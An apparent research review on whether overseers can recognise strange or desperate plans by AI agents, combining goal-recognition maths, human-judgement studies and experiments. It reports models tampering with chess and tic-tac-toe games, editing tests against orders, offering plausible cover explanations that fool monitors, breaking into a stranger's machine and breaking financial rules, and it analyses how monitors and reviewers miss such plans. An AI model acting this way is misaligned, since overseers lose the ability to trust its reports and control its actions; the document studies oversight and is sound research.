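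Suppose the man takes the route he thinks is more likely to work. An observer who shares his estimates will give that choice a probability of at least one half, however poor its odds of success. A sensible agent's desperate plan therefore surprises an observer only if the two disagree about the alternatives. An AI agent and its observer might disagree about whether a password still works or whether a server is running.

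Overseers can learn about such obstacles by watching. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 90% chance that the door is unlocked. An unlocked door always opens and a locked one gives way 1% of the time, so the door's overall chance of opening is just over 90%. If the man pushes it once and it stays shut, the observer knows that it is locked and lowers that chance to 1%. The probability that he tries the vent then rises from 0.053 to 0.83. An AI agent's failed attempts usually stay in its log, so an overseer who reads the whole log may find the next step natural even if it might look strange on its own.

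The calculation compares only ways of getting into the storeroom, so it leaves out the possibility that the man gives up and goes home. This omission is serious for AI agents because an overseer who expects a blocked agent to stop and report the problem will find the use of the vent strange, even after seeing the door fail.

The formula also counts only the best alternative, which Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge is an approximation. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Similarly, it gives 0.053 whether a man ignores one door with a 90% chance or three such doors, although counting all three would give 0.05 / 2.75, or 0.018. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that an observer should be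 more surprised when an agent passes over more good plans. If they are right, someone who knows many standard ways to do a task will find an odd one stranger than a novice would, unless that person also knows that the standard ways are unavailable.

### What a surprised observer concludes

Surprise can lead an observer to mistake the thief for someone innocent. Suppose the observer initially thinks the man is equally likely to be a thief or a cleaner who has come to work on the shaft, and that a cleaner would enter the vent 90% of the time. If the observer thinks the door works, they expect a thief to use it, so seeing the man enter the vent lowers the probability that he is a thief to 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.9), or about 6%. If the observer knows that the door has rusted shut, the probability is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.9), or about 48%.

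An observer with no innocent explanation at hand may reach a more useful conclusion. Sreedharan and colleagues add an extra hypothesis, that the agent is unlike anything the observer has in mind. Under this hypothesis every possible behavior is equally likely, and the observer starts by giving it a low probability. Suppose the observer is 95% sure that the man wants to get into the storeroom and chooses his route in the usual way, and gives the remaining 5% to the unknown, under which he might take the vent or the door with equal probability. After he takes the vent, the unknown has a probability of

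(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.053) ≈ 0.33

For the observer who knows about the rusted door, the same calculation gives about 0.03. The first observer now sees a one-in-three chance of having misunderstood the man, which is a good reason to walk over and ask him.

What counts as legible also changes when the observer allows for explanations they haven't considered. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that may be delivering either coffee or mail. If it takes a path that makes no sense for mail, then under older definitions the path is a clear sign that it is delivering coffee. But if the path is odd for coffee too, the observer may decide that the robot is doing neither.

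Whether strangeness helps or hinders recognition thus depends partly on what other explanations the observer can think of. Observers look again at a strange step if they can't explain it, but they misjudge it if a harmless explanation comes to mind. Ordinary technical work offers many harmless explanations. For instance, an agent that reads a password file might be fixing a broken login.

### One leap or ten steps

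A plan of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has the same overall chance as a single step that works 10.7% of the time. When −ln *p* is the cost, both plans cost about 2.23, so an observer who considered only these two would assign each a probability of one half. In practice, though, the plans look very different. To get into a concert without a ticket, someone might run past the guard at the door, or they might befriend a stagehand, learn the crew's schedule, borrow a uniform and take seven more steps, each of which will probably work.

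The answer is very different if every action costs 1, which is Ramírez and Geffner's default. The long plan then costs nine more than the short one, and with β = 1 an observer would expect it with a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*⁹), or about 0.0001. Distance can also depend on the actions that two plans share, as Sreedharan and colleagues allow in their book. By that measure the two plans are far apart, but which one is stranger depends on what the observer expected. People at a concert hall, for example, may be used to gate-crashers. The chance of success alone therefore cannot determine which plan looks stranger.

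An observer who checks a long plan one step at a time can also miss its poor odds. Suppose each step of the agent's plan has an 80% chance of success, and the observer can always think of an alternative with a 90% chance. The probability of each step the agent takes is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 0.47, which is hardly surprising. Over ten steps, however, the agent's plan would succeed only 10.7% of the time and the alternatives 35% of the time, so the probability of the whole plan is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.349), or about 0.24. If the agent took a single step with the same 10.7% chance, against the same 35% alternative, the observer would see the 0.24 immediately.

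The two plans leave different evidence when they fail. If the agent stops at the first failed step, it tries about four and a half of the ten steps on average, and 59% of attempts end within the first four. The overseer then sees only the opening of the plan, not the result that would have revealed the goal. By contrast, when the guard catches someone at the door, there is little doubt about what they wanted. For overseers who hope to learn from failed attempts, the goal legibility of early steps matters most in long plans that are unlikely to work, because these plans seldom get further.

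### Confident plans that look just as strange

Suppose the man at the storeroom once installed the ventilation system. He knows that the shaft is wide and ends right above the shelves, so he gives the vent a 95% chance of working. The observer still gives the vent 5% and the door 90%, so the result is still 0.053. The formula uses only the observer's estimates, so the man looks as strange as he would if he were desperate.

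*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) traces this problem through research on goal recognition. Researchers generally say they assume a rational agent, but they usually judge its rationality by the observer's costs instead of the agent's. An agent that makes the best choice by its own costs may then look irrational, as with the robot whose protruding arm might hit the wall.

Persiani and Hellström describe another example. A robot is searching a building full of toxic gas for survivors while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map doesn't show. If it takes the most efficient route, the commander might think it is heading for a different room. The most legible route leads away from the other rooms on the map, but it crosses some of the obstacles and is less efficient. To make its destination clear, the robot has to work out how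 its route looks to someone who doesn't know where the obstacles are.

Sometimes the observer has all the facts but can't do the calculation. A commenter on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* cites chess tablebases, which contain perfect play for positions with few pieces. One six-piece position takes 262 moves to win. People can see the pieces and know the rules and the goal, yet they can make little sense of the moves. The commenter argues that people break problems into small parts because their time, computing power and ability to communicate are limited, and that an AI with looser limits could use plans that don't divide into such parts.

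Another commenter expects an AI to avoid plans that depend on long chains of unpredictable events, such as manipulating a network of people, and thinks its plans would look less weird as a result. This is plausible for an agent that wants a high chance of success, but an overseer may still not recognize a reliable plan if it depends on facts the overseer lacks. An AI agent can have such facts without superhuman abilities, for example by reading thousands of lines of configuration files that its overseer has never opened.

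A strange plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent has run out of good options, since it may instead have found a better one. An overseer who assumes that every strange plan is unlikely to succeed could allow one that will probably work.

### Mistaken observers and irrational agents

Masters and Vered list 20 assumptions that goal-recognition research makes, often without stating them. By default, the observer is competent and shares the agent's model of the world, and the agent behaves as though nobody were watching. The agent also pursues one goal that never changes. But an agent that is struggling may well change its goal. If it can't fix a faulty program, for example, it may try just to make the program pass its tests. An observer who assumes a constant goal will then try to explain the agent's behavior before and after the change with a single goal. According to Masters and Vered,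 some researchers began to study changing goals in 2005, but the work did not catch on.

The assumption that agents act rationally has drawn more attention, partly because people don't seem to depend on it. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, people in earlier experiments often identified a goal faster from inefficient movements than from efficient ones. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, examined how Ramírez and Geffner's formula behaves when an agent wastes effort. Their agent heads straight for the first of three goals on a grid, then walks in loops that return to the same cell. The loops are pointless whichever goal it has, so an observer should become less sure of the first goal. But with β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of that goal from 42% to 47% after one loop and 48% after ten.

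Masters and Sardina proved that this happens whenever the agent's behavior adds the same unnecessary cost to every goal. For example, if Δ is 0 for one goal and 1 for another, and β = 1, the formula gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.27, so the first has 65% of the total. Adding 3 to both costs lowers the scores to 0.047 and 0.018. The second score falls proportionally further, so the first goal's share rises to about 72%. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1 hides how low they both are, and so hides that neither goal explains the behavior well.

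Their remedy is a rationality measure. For each goal, they divide the cost of the cheapest plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that includes what the agent has done so far, and they take the highest of these ratios:

*R* = max [cost(*G*) / cost(*G* with *O*)]

An agent on an optimal path to any goal scores 1. An agent whose behavior has at least doubled the cost of reaching every goal scores 0.5 or less. Masters and Sardina then set β to *R* raised to a constant power, and replace the old score with exp(−βΔ). As *R* falls, the goals' probabilities move closer together. With a power of 2, the looping agent's first goal has a probability of 98% when the agent first reaches the cell, 58% after one loop and 34% after ten, barely above the one-third it started with. They suggest that a system could treat this loss of confidence as a sign of possible deception, or as a reason to watch the agent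 more closely.

But an observer can't tell from a low *R* what the agent is trying to do. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, note that goal recognition can flag irrational behavior but can't explain it. They regard suspicion as a state of the observer, not a property of the behavior, so the same actions may worry one person and seem innocent to another. In their account, an observer is suspicious only if they are unsure of the agent's motives and believe that one of its possible goals is dangerous.

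The storeroom example shows how much this depends on the observer's list of goals. If getting into the storeroom is the only goal on the list, an observer who believes the door works calculates *R* as −ln 0.9 / −ln 0.05, or about 0.04, and the man looks almost completely irrational. An observer who knows the door has rusted shut gets 1, because the vent is the best route. But if the first observer's list also includes cleaning the shaft, *R* is 1 for that observer too, since a cleaner would enter the vent. The observer then gets no warning and concludes with some confidence that the man has come to clean.

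## How people judge unusual and unlikely plans

The observer who mistakes the thief in the ventilation shaft for a cleaner is hypothetical, part of a calculation. Real people have judged robots, animated figures, written stories and, more recently, the plans of AI agents. Their judgments partly agree with the formulas but also show weaknesses that the formulas leave out.

### Robots that take the long way round

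A surprising movement can make a goal clearer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a motion predictable if people who know the goal would expect it, and legible if people who see the motion can infer the goal. When a robot reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together, people expect its hand to move in a straight line, but for much of the way that line could lead to either cup. If the hand swings out to the left, the path is less expected, but people can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

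In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path and tested the resulting motions on people with no experience of the system. Exaggerating the motion made the robot's goal easier to infer within this limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became much less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

Slightly unusual behavior may therefore help an overseer, while very unusual behavior hinders. But these robots exaggerated their movements in a direction chosen to reveal the goal. An agent that takes a detour only because its usual route is blocked may not reveal its goal by doing so.

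Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, directly measured how strange a robot's plans seemed to people. Thirteen people watched videos of a robot building towers of three to five blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. For each of eight problems, the viewers saw the plan that took the robot the least effort and one from a program that had learned which actions people find understandable. They marked whether each action seemed to contribute to the tower, then scored the whole plan from 1 to 10.

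The viewers could make sense of 77.8% of the actions in the plans that took the least effort and 97.3% of those in the other plans. The average scores were 6.92 and 9.65. In one problem, the plan that took the least effort left a heavy block where it was and stacked two light ones on top of it. The plan that made more sense to people moved the heavy block, which took fewer actions but more effort.

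The plan that was better for the robot looked stranger to the viewers because they lacked a fact that the robot had. Zhang and colleagues chose problems where this was likely to happen, so their figures don't show how common it is. They also told the viewers the goal beforehand, so the experiment measured how strange a plan looked, not whether viewers could recognize it.

An agent can make its plans look normal with little extra effort. In simulations of a rover collecting resources, a program that aimed for understandable plans needed at most about 10% more steps than one that considered only efficiency. This supports the view that desperate plans are easier to notice, since an agent can switch to a more normal-looking plan only if it has other workable options.

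### Reading a goal from a failed attempt

People seem to infer goals much as Ramírez and Geffner's program does, by finding the goal that would make the actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested this in three experiments in which participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where they were heading. A model that inferred the figures' goals from their movements, on the assumption that the figures were roughly rational, came close to the participants' answers.

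In the first experiment, the model matched people's judgments better when it allowed the figure to change its goal along the way. When a figure headed toward one target and then turned toward another, viewers concluded that it had changed its mind. Making this kind of inference would help an overseer whose agent gives up on fixing a program and starts trying to get past its tests. It could also mislead the overseer, because an agent going around an obstacle the overseer can't see may appear to have changed its goal.

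It is harder to infer the goal of an agent that fails outright. Someone might use up their only key on the nearest door, then find that the treasure is behind another. An observer who assumes careful planning would rule out the treasure as the goal, since a careful planner who wanted it would have saved the key. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a program that avoids this mistake. It models the agent as planning for a limited time, acting, and then planning again. Because this model allows for dead ends, the program can infer goals even from behavior that includes backtracking or an irreversible failure. A failed attempt can therefore still be evidence of the goal, at least for an observer who models the agent's limits correctly.

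Even small children can use that information. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had an adult try to pull apart a toy dumbbell, with a hand slipping off the end each time. Eighteen-month-olds who had seen only these failures then pulled the toy apart about as often as children who had seen an adult succeed, so failure did not make the goal harder to recognize. Adults, as mentioned earlier, have often identified a goal faster from inefficient movements than from efficient ones.

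Meltzoff's adult, however, almost succeeded, and the children could see everything relevant. An AI agent's plan may fail at the second of ten steps, on a system the overseer has never used. None of these experiments compared failed and successful attempts under such conditions, so they support only the conclusion that failure doesn't hide a goal when the attempt gets close to it.

### Two strange moves in Go

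In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play at that stage. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo included a network trained on human games to predict what a person would play, and according to its developers at Google DeepMind, this network estimated the chance of a human choosing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo months earlier, was puzzled at first but soon called the move beautiful.

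The fourth game has a better example of a desperate plan, this time by the human. Lee was losing when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. He later said it was the only move he could see. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was also about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly, and Lee won his only game of the match. Later analysis found replies that would have defeated the move, so Lee's success depended on AlphaGo's mistake.

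A move played with confidence and one played in desperation were equally strange by the same measure. Experts first thought the confident move was a mistake, while commentators soon praised the desperate one.

Move 37 proves that experts can mistake a sound plan for a blunder, even in a game they have studied all their lives, but two moves can't show how often this happens. People remember both moves because they worked, and don't celebrate the many odd moves that really were blunders. Everyone watching also knew the goal and the rules, so there was no forbidden plan to recognize.

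### When detail makes a story believable

Overseers often judge a plan from a written account, and a good account can seem more probable than it is. Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely together than either is alone:

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

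Some psychologists object that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and the error becomes rarer when the question asks how many people fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated part of this objection by asking students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still picked the less likely one. Training helped, but 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error when rating the two statements.

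Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, as Linda's politics did. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a sketch of a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings from most to least likely. Half the students saw the statement that he had killed an employee. The other half saw the same statement with the motive that he wanted to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above drug addiction, compared with 50% in the second. The motive excluded killings for any other reason, such as revenge or self-defense, so it could only have lowered the probability.

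Professionals make this mistake too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

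Tversky and Kahneman thought that a detailed but unlikely plan will seem more likely to work than it is. They warned that people who imagine a scenario tend to overrate outcomes that come from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, relative to outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A reader of a ten-step plan can picture each step going well but has no single failure to picture, even though the plan as a whole may be likely to fail.

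This argument has two limits. First, added details make a story more convincing only if they fit. Participants rated "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" as less likely than either half of the statement, so a desperate plan with an odd step in the middle may gain nothing from being detailed. Second, the effect can be too small to matter. The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as the others, but it was still less than 1 in 200. Someone whose job is to prepare for realistic threats would probably ignore a plan with odds like that, however coherent the story.

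For recognition, the effect of a stated motive may matter more than the effect on the odds. An agent that opens a password file may write that it is repairing a broken login. That reason is plausible but not obvious in advance, the kind of motive Tversky and Kahneman found most persuasive. A suspicious colleague could have the opposite effect by suggesting a malicious motive. But the agent usually writes the first account, and nobody has tested how strongly that account sways its overseers.

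### Reviewing the plans of AI agents

Studies of people checking AI agents come closest to an overseer's work, though they deal with mistakes rather than misconduct. For the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people online to work with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. They analyzed results from 248 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

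Some participants could edit the plan or correct the assistant as it worked. Sixty-three could do neither, so their answers show most clearly how people judge a plan as written. The last column of the table gives the share of their runs in which the assistant did the task correctly.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
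| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so they were practically unable to tell the two apart. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one transaction. The trip plan was fine, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

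He and colleagues meant to vary only the quality of the plans, but the chance of success also varied, from 0% to 98%. People's trust hardly changed with it. This is probably the closest test of whether people can see that a plan is unlikely to work, and they could not. However, the study covers only six tasks, which differed in many other ways. For instance, all the flawed plans belonged to the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier. The assistant also had no information that its odds were poor, so none of these plans was desperate.

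Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. Of the 121 participants who could edit them, 104 changed at least one plan. Among those who could not correct the assistant later, success on the currency task rose from 0% to 10%, but success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% because people introduced errors into a correct plan. One participant said they left most plans alone because "they looked fine".

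Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems among people who could follow every step. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent that displayed its actions and screenshots. Excluding runs with technical errors or too little time, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

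Participants in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had been "reasonable". In the second study, which compared three displays, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the process. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with this display, but there was no meaningful difference in their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent with the new display than with the old one. People might be similarly confident in a forbidden plan if its process looked reasonable.

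The way a run is displayed affects which errors people notice. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked completed runs that contained a known mistake, using either a chat log or a diagram of the workflow. In one task, the agent should have written non-fiction books to a separate sheet but had left out that branch. 67% of participants using the log judged the run correctly, as did all of those using the diagram. In another, the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, and only 17% of those using the log judged the run correctly. The diagram helped less when the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a real European one, because the workflow's structure was correct and the error was factual. A diagram of an agent's steps may also not show whether the agent has permission to use a system.

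Reviewers may not ask whether a plan will work. The developers interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026) often checked whether a coding agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would succeed. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code, having already seen the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 other developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

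In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to participants' mental effort. But participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so overseers may not choose the better method on their own.

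### The missing experiment

The experiments on robots varied how efficient or expected a movement was. Tversky and Kahneman varied the detail in a story, and the studies of AI agents varied whether a plan was correct or how people viewed it. No known study has deliberately varied a plan's chance of success and then measured whether people recognized the plan, though such a study would not be especially hard to do.

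Low odds of success could affect recognition by changing which plan the agent chooses or by changing how an overseer interprets a plan, for instance by making it seem too hopeless to be serious. These two effects need separate comparisons.

To test the first, researchers could give one model a set of tasks in a simulated company, each requiring a file that the agent is not allowed to open. In half the runs, several forbidden ways to reach the file would usually work. In the other half, every way would fail 95% of the time. The agent would know these odds, and the researchers would record its own estimate before it acted. Using the same model throughout would help them avoid mistaking a lack of skill for desperation. The researchers would probably have to instruct the model to try to get the file, since it might otherwise stop and report the problem. That instruction would make the runs somewhat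 less realistic.

In the second comparison, every overseer would read the same record of an agent's actions. Some would learn that the company's defenses nearly always stop such attempts, and others would learn that they usually succeed. Any difference between the two groups' judgments would come from their beliefs about the odds of success.

Each record should end before the outcome, so that error messages don't reveal which plans failed. Another group could see the error messages too, to measure how much the messages help. Nobody would intervene during the runs, which rules out the most awkward alternative explanation for a link between low odds and visibility, that plans fail because someone notices them.

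After reading each record, overseers would write down what the agent was trying to do and whether it was allowed. They would count as recognizing a forbidden plan only if they got both right. They would also rate how strange the plan was and estimate its chance of success. If desperate plans proved harder to recognize, researchers could check whether this was still true among plans that overseers rated equally strange.

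The records must include permitted plans that look similar, such as an administrator's agent opening the same file with authorization. Otherwise an overseer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. A standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose overseers object to 70% of forbidden plans and 20% of permitted ones when the plans look ordinary. Then *d*′ is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. If they object to 85% of forbidden plans and 50% of permitted ones when the plans look strange, *d*′ is about 1.04. They would catch more forbidden plans but be worse at telling them apart, which is how strangeness could attract attention and hinder understanding at the same time.

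Forbidden plans should also be rare, which makes the experiment larger, because people who expect one in every other record will look harder than overseers do at work. Researchers would need about 355 judgments of forbidden plans in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recognition from 70% to 60%. If one record in 20 contained a forbidden plan and each person read 30 records, that would take about 470 people, nearly twice as many as He and colleagues included in their analysis. The experiment would need somewhat more people to allow for each person judging several plans.

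## Experiments on AI agents whose chances are poor

Suppose a student has to take an exam in a subject she never studied, so she has no hope of passing honestly. If the answer key is in an unlocked drawer, she can copy it and will probably pass. If the drawer has a three-digit lock and she has time for only one guess, her chance of opening it is one in a thousand. Both plans break the rules, and she considers both because she can't pass honestly. Guessing the combination is a desperate plan, whereas copying from the unlocked drawer is a shortcut, meaning a forbidden plan that she expects to work.

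Researchers have often given AI agents an opponent they can't beat or a test that no correct program can pass. These experiments show that agents sometimes break rules when they can't succeed honestly. In most of the experiments, however, breaking the rules was fairly easy, and the researchers seldom recorded how likely the agent thought its plan was to succeed.

Experiments with easy shortcuts may make blocked agents look less strange than desperate ones would. Suppose an observer wrongly thinks the student has a 90% chance of passing honestly, and set aside any scruples she might have. By the formula for the vent and the door, with β = 1, the observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to her copying from the unlocked drawer if that also offers a 90% chance of passing. The observer assigns a probability of only 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9), or about 0.001, to her making the single guess at the lock.

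### Unbeatable opponents

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both trained to reason at length before acting, often tampered with the game without encouragement. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked that training, did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

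The message to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes close to the manipulation a study of desperate plans would need, because it changed only the information the models had about their odds and not the game itself. But it may also have worked as a hint that the researchers wanted to see something other than chess.

Some forms of tampering were much easier to notice than others. If a model overwrote the file that stored the position, anyone following the game would see the pieces suddenly change places. If it used a second copy of Stockfish to choose its moves, they would see only good moves, and the tampering would show only in the record of the model's commands. Even an overseer who understood what the model was doing might not have called it forbidden, because the task was to beat the engine, and o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that this did not necessarily mean winning fairly.

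In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played a simpler game, tic-tac-toe, against a program that never makes a mistake, so the best honest result was a draw. Most of the models that cheated edited the file that stored the board. They removed the opponent's pieces, gave themselves an extra turn, or set up a position one move from victory. Others, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to rewrite the opponent's program to make it play badly. Anyone who saw the previous move would notice missing pieces, but a win against a sabotaged opponent looks ordinary. An honest win was impossible in both cases, so the chance of winning honestly did not determine how visible the cheating was.

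When instructed not to lose, many of the models left the game. This was an ordinary way to satisfy the instructions, and an observer would easily have understood it.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Programmers check their code with unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. In one task, the correct output was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating.

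GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved repairing large open-source projects when one test had a wrong answer, and on 54% when an added test contradicted an existing one. On short tasks that called for a single function, it cheated 2.9% of the time when one test had a wrong answer. On short tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to write the function and not modify the tests. Stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

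Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests was 33% when they could submit once and 38% when they could read the error messages and try again. We would expect this if agents turn to cheating as an honest solution seems less likely, but retrying also gave them more chances to find a cheat that worked.

Another result fits desperation less well. Zhong and colleagues found the most cheating on tasks that were easiest in their original form, although they note that one might expect more on harder tasks. No altered task could be passed honestly, so difficulty could only affect the chance of passing by cheating. To cheat on a complicated repair, a model still has to understand much of the code. The models therefore seem to have cheated most where cheating was most likely to work.

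The way Zhong and colleagues measured cheating may have contributed to this pattern. Their cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model passed, so it excludes failed attempts to cheat. Most desperate plans should fail, so the rate would leave out most of any that the models tried.

The successful cheats ranged from blatant to ingenious. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, against explicit orders. Anyone can see these edits by comparing the files before and after. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. When one test required an error code to match two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once made a program count how often it had run, so that it could give a different answer the second time. A programmer would have to read this code closely to notice how strange it is.

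Zhong and colleagues tested whether two AI monitors could recognize the cheating, but did not test people. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the repair tasks. In one cheat that a monitor missed, the task was to make a database tool use new setting names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and explained that it was preserving "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs would still work. Programmers often have to do this, so the monitor accepted the explanation. Like the motive in Tversky and Kahneman's story about the businessman, it was easy to believe once someone had offered it.

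Every instance of cheating in this monitoring test had succeeded, so the results don't show whether monitors would find it easier to catch an agent whose cheating kept failing.

More recent models still cheat on impossible programming tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's evaluations, gives cheating rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. A prompt that discouraged cheating lowered Opus 4.6's rate to 37.5% and Mythos Preview's to 20.0%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

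The essay *AI emotions and aligned behavior* reports a higher rate from a small experiment modeled on ImpossibleBench, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 83 of 100 attempts at easy problems with contradictory tests. However, its instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so an overseer could reasonably conclude that cheating was allowed.

### Giving the agent a way out

In ImpossibleBench, the strict instructions told the models to stop if a test was wrong, but the models had no way to end the task, so they kept receiving error messages and had to carry on. Zhong and colleagues also tested letting the models submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the task at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

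Such an option raises *W*, the value of not trying, in the break-even formula. The agent still has the same poor chance of passing honestly, but it now has an acceptable alternative. The new instructions also made it clearer that the researchers wanted to hear about faulty tests, which could have reduced cheating even if the models did not compare their options.

Anthropic found something similar when it replayed part of a hacking exercise in which the target machine had shut down. In the original run, an unreleased research model had looked for other machines and broken into one that belonged to a stranger. In the replay, new instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it did so every time within four turns of discovering the shutdown. When the replay began later, as the model was considering whether the internet it had reached was real,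 it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to quit may therefore work best before the agent has settled on another plan.

Some models seek help on their own when a rule conflicts with their goal. *GAIN* (2026) compares how people and language models act in situations where following a norm conflicts with reaching a goal. People followed the norm 71.8% of the time without pressure and 42% to 52% of the time under various kinds of pressure. GPT-5, by contrast, referred the decision to someone else more often under pressure, in 54% to 72% of cases compared with 31.3% without it. An overseer could easily recognize that response because it consists of telling someone about the problem.

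Agents also break rules when their usual route is open. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models worked in simulated financial settings. Without being asked to, they broke rules at rates between 10.1% for GLM-5 and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every model refused an outright request to exceed a certain cap, yet several exceeded it when given only a target for returns. An experimenter who blocks an agent's honest route and then observes misconduct needs to know how much would have occurred with that route open. In ImpossibleBench, for example, Zhong and colleagues found some real cheating in runs on the original tasks, which the models could have solved honestly.

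### Cheap long shots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on abilities and risks published with the models, describes a case much like that of the student with one guess at a combination lock. Anthropic gave its models tasks on a simulated computer that opened with a login page, but did not give them a password. Every model tried to guess one in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also did something more serious to the simulated computer.

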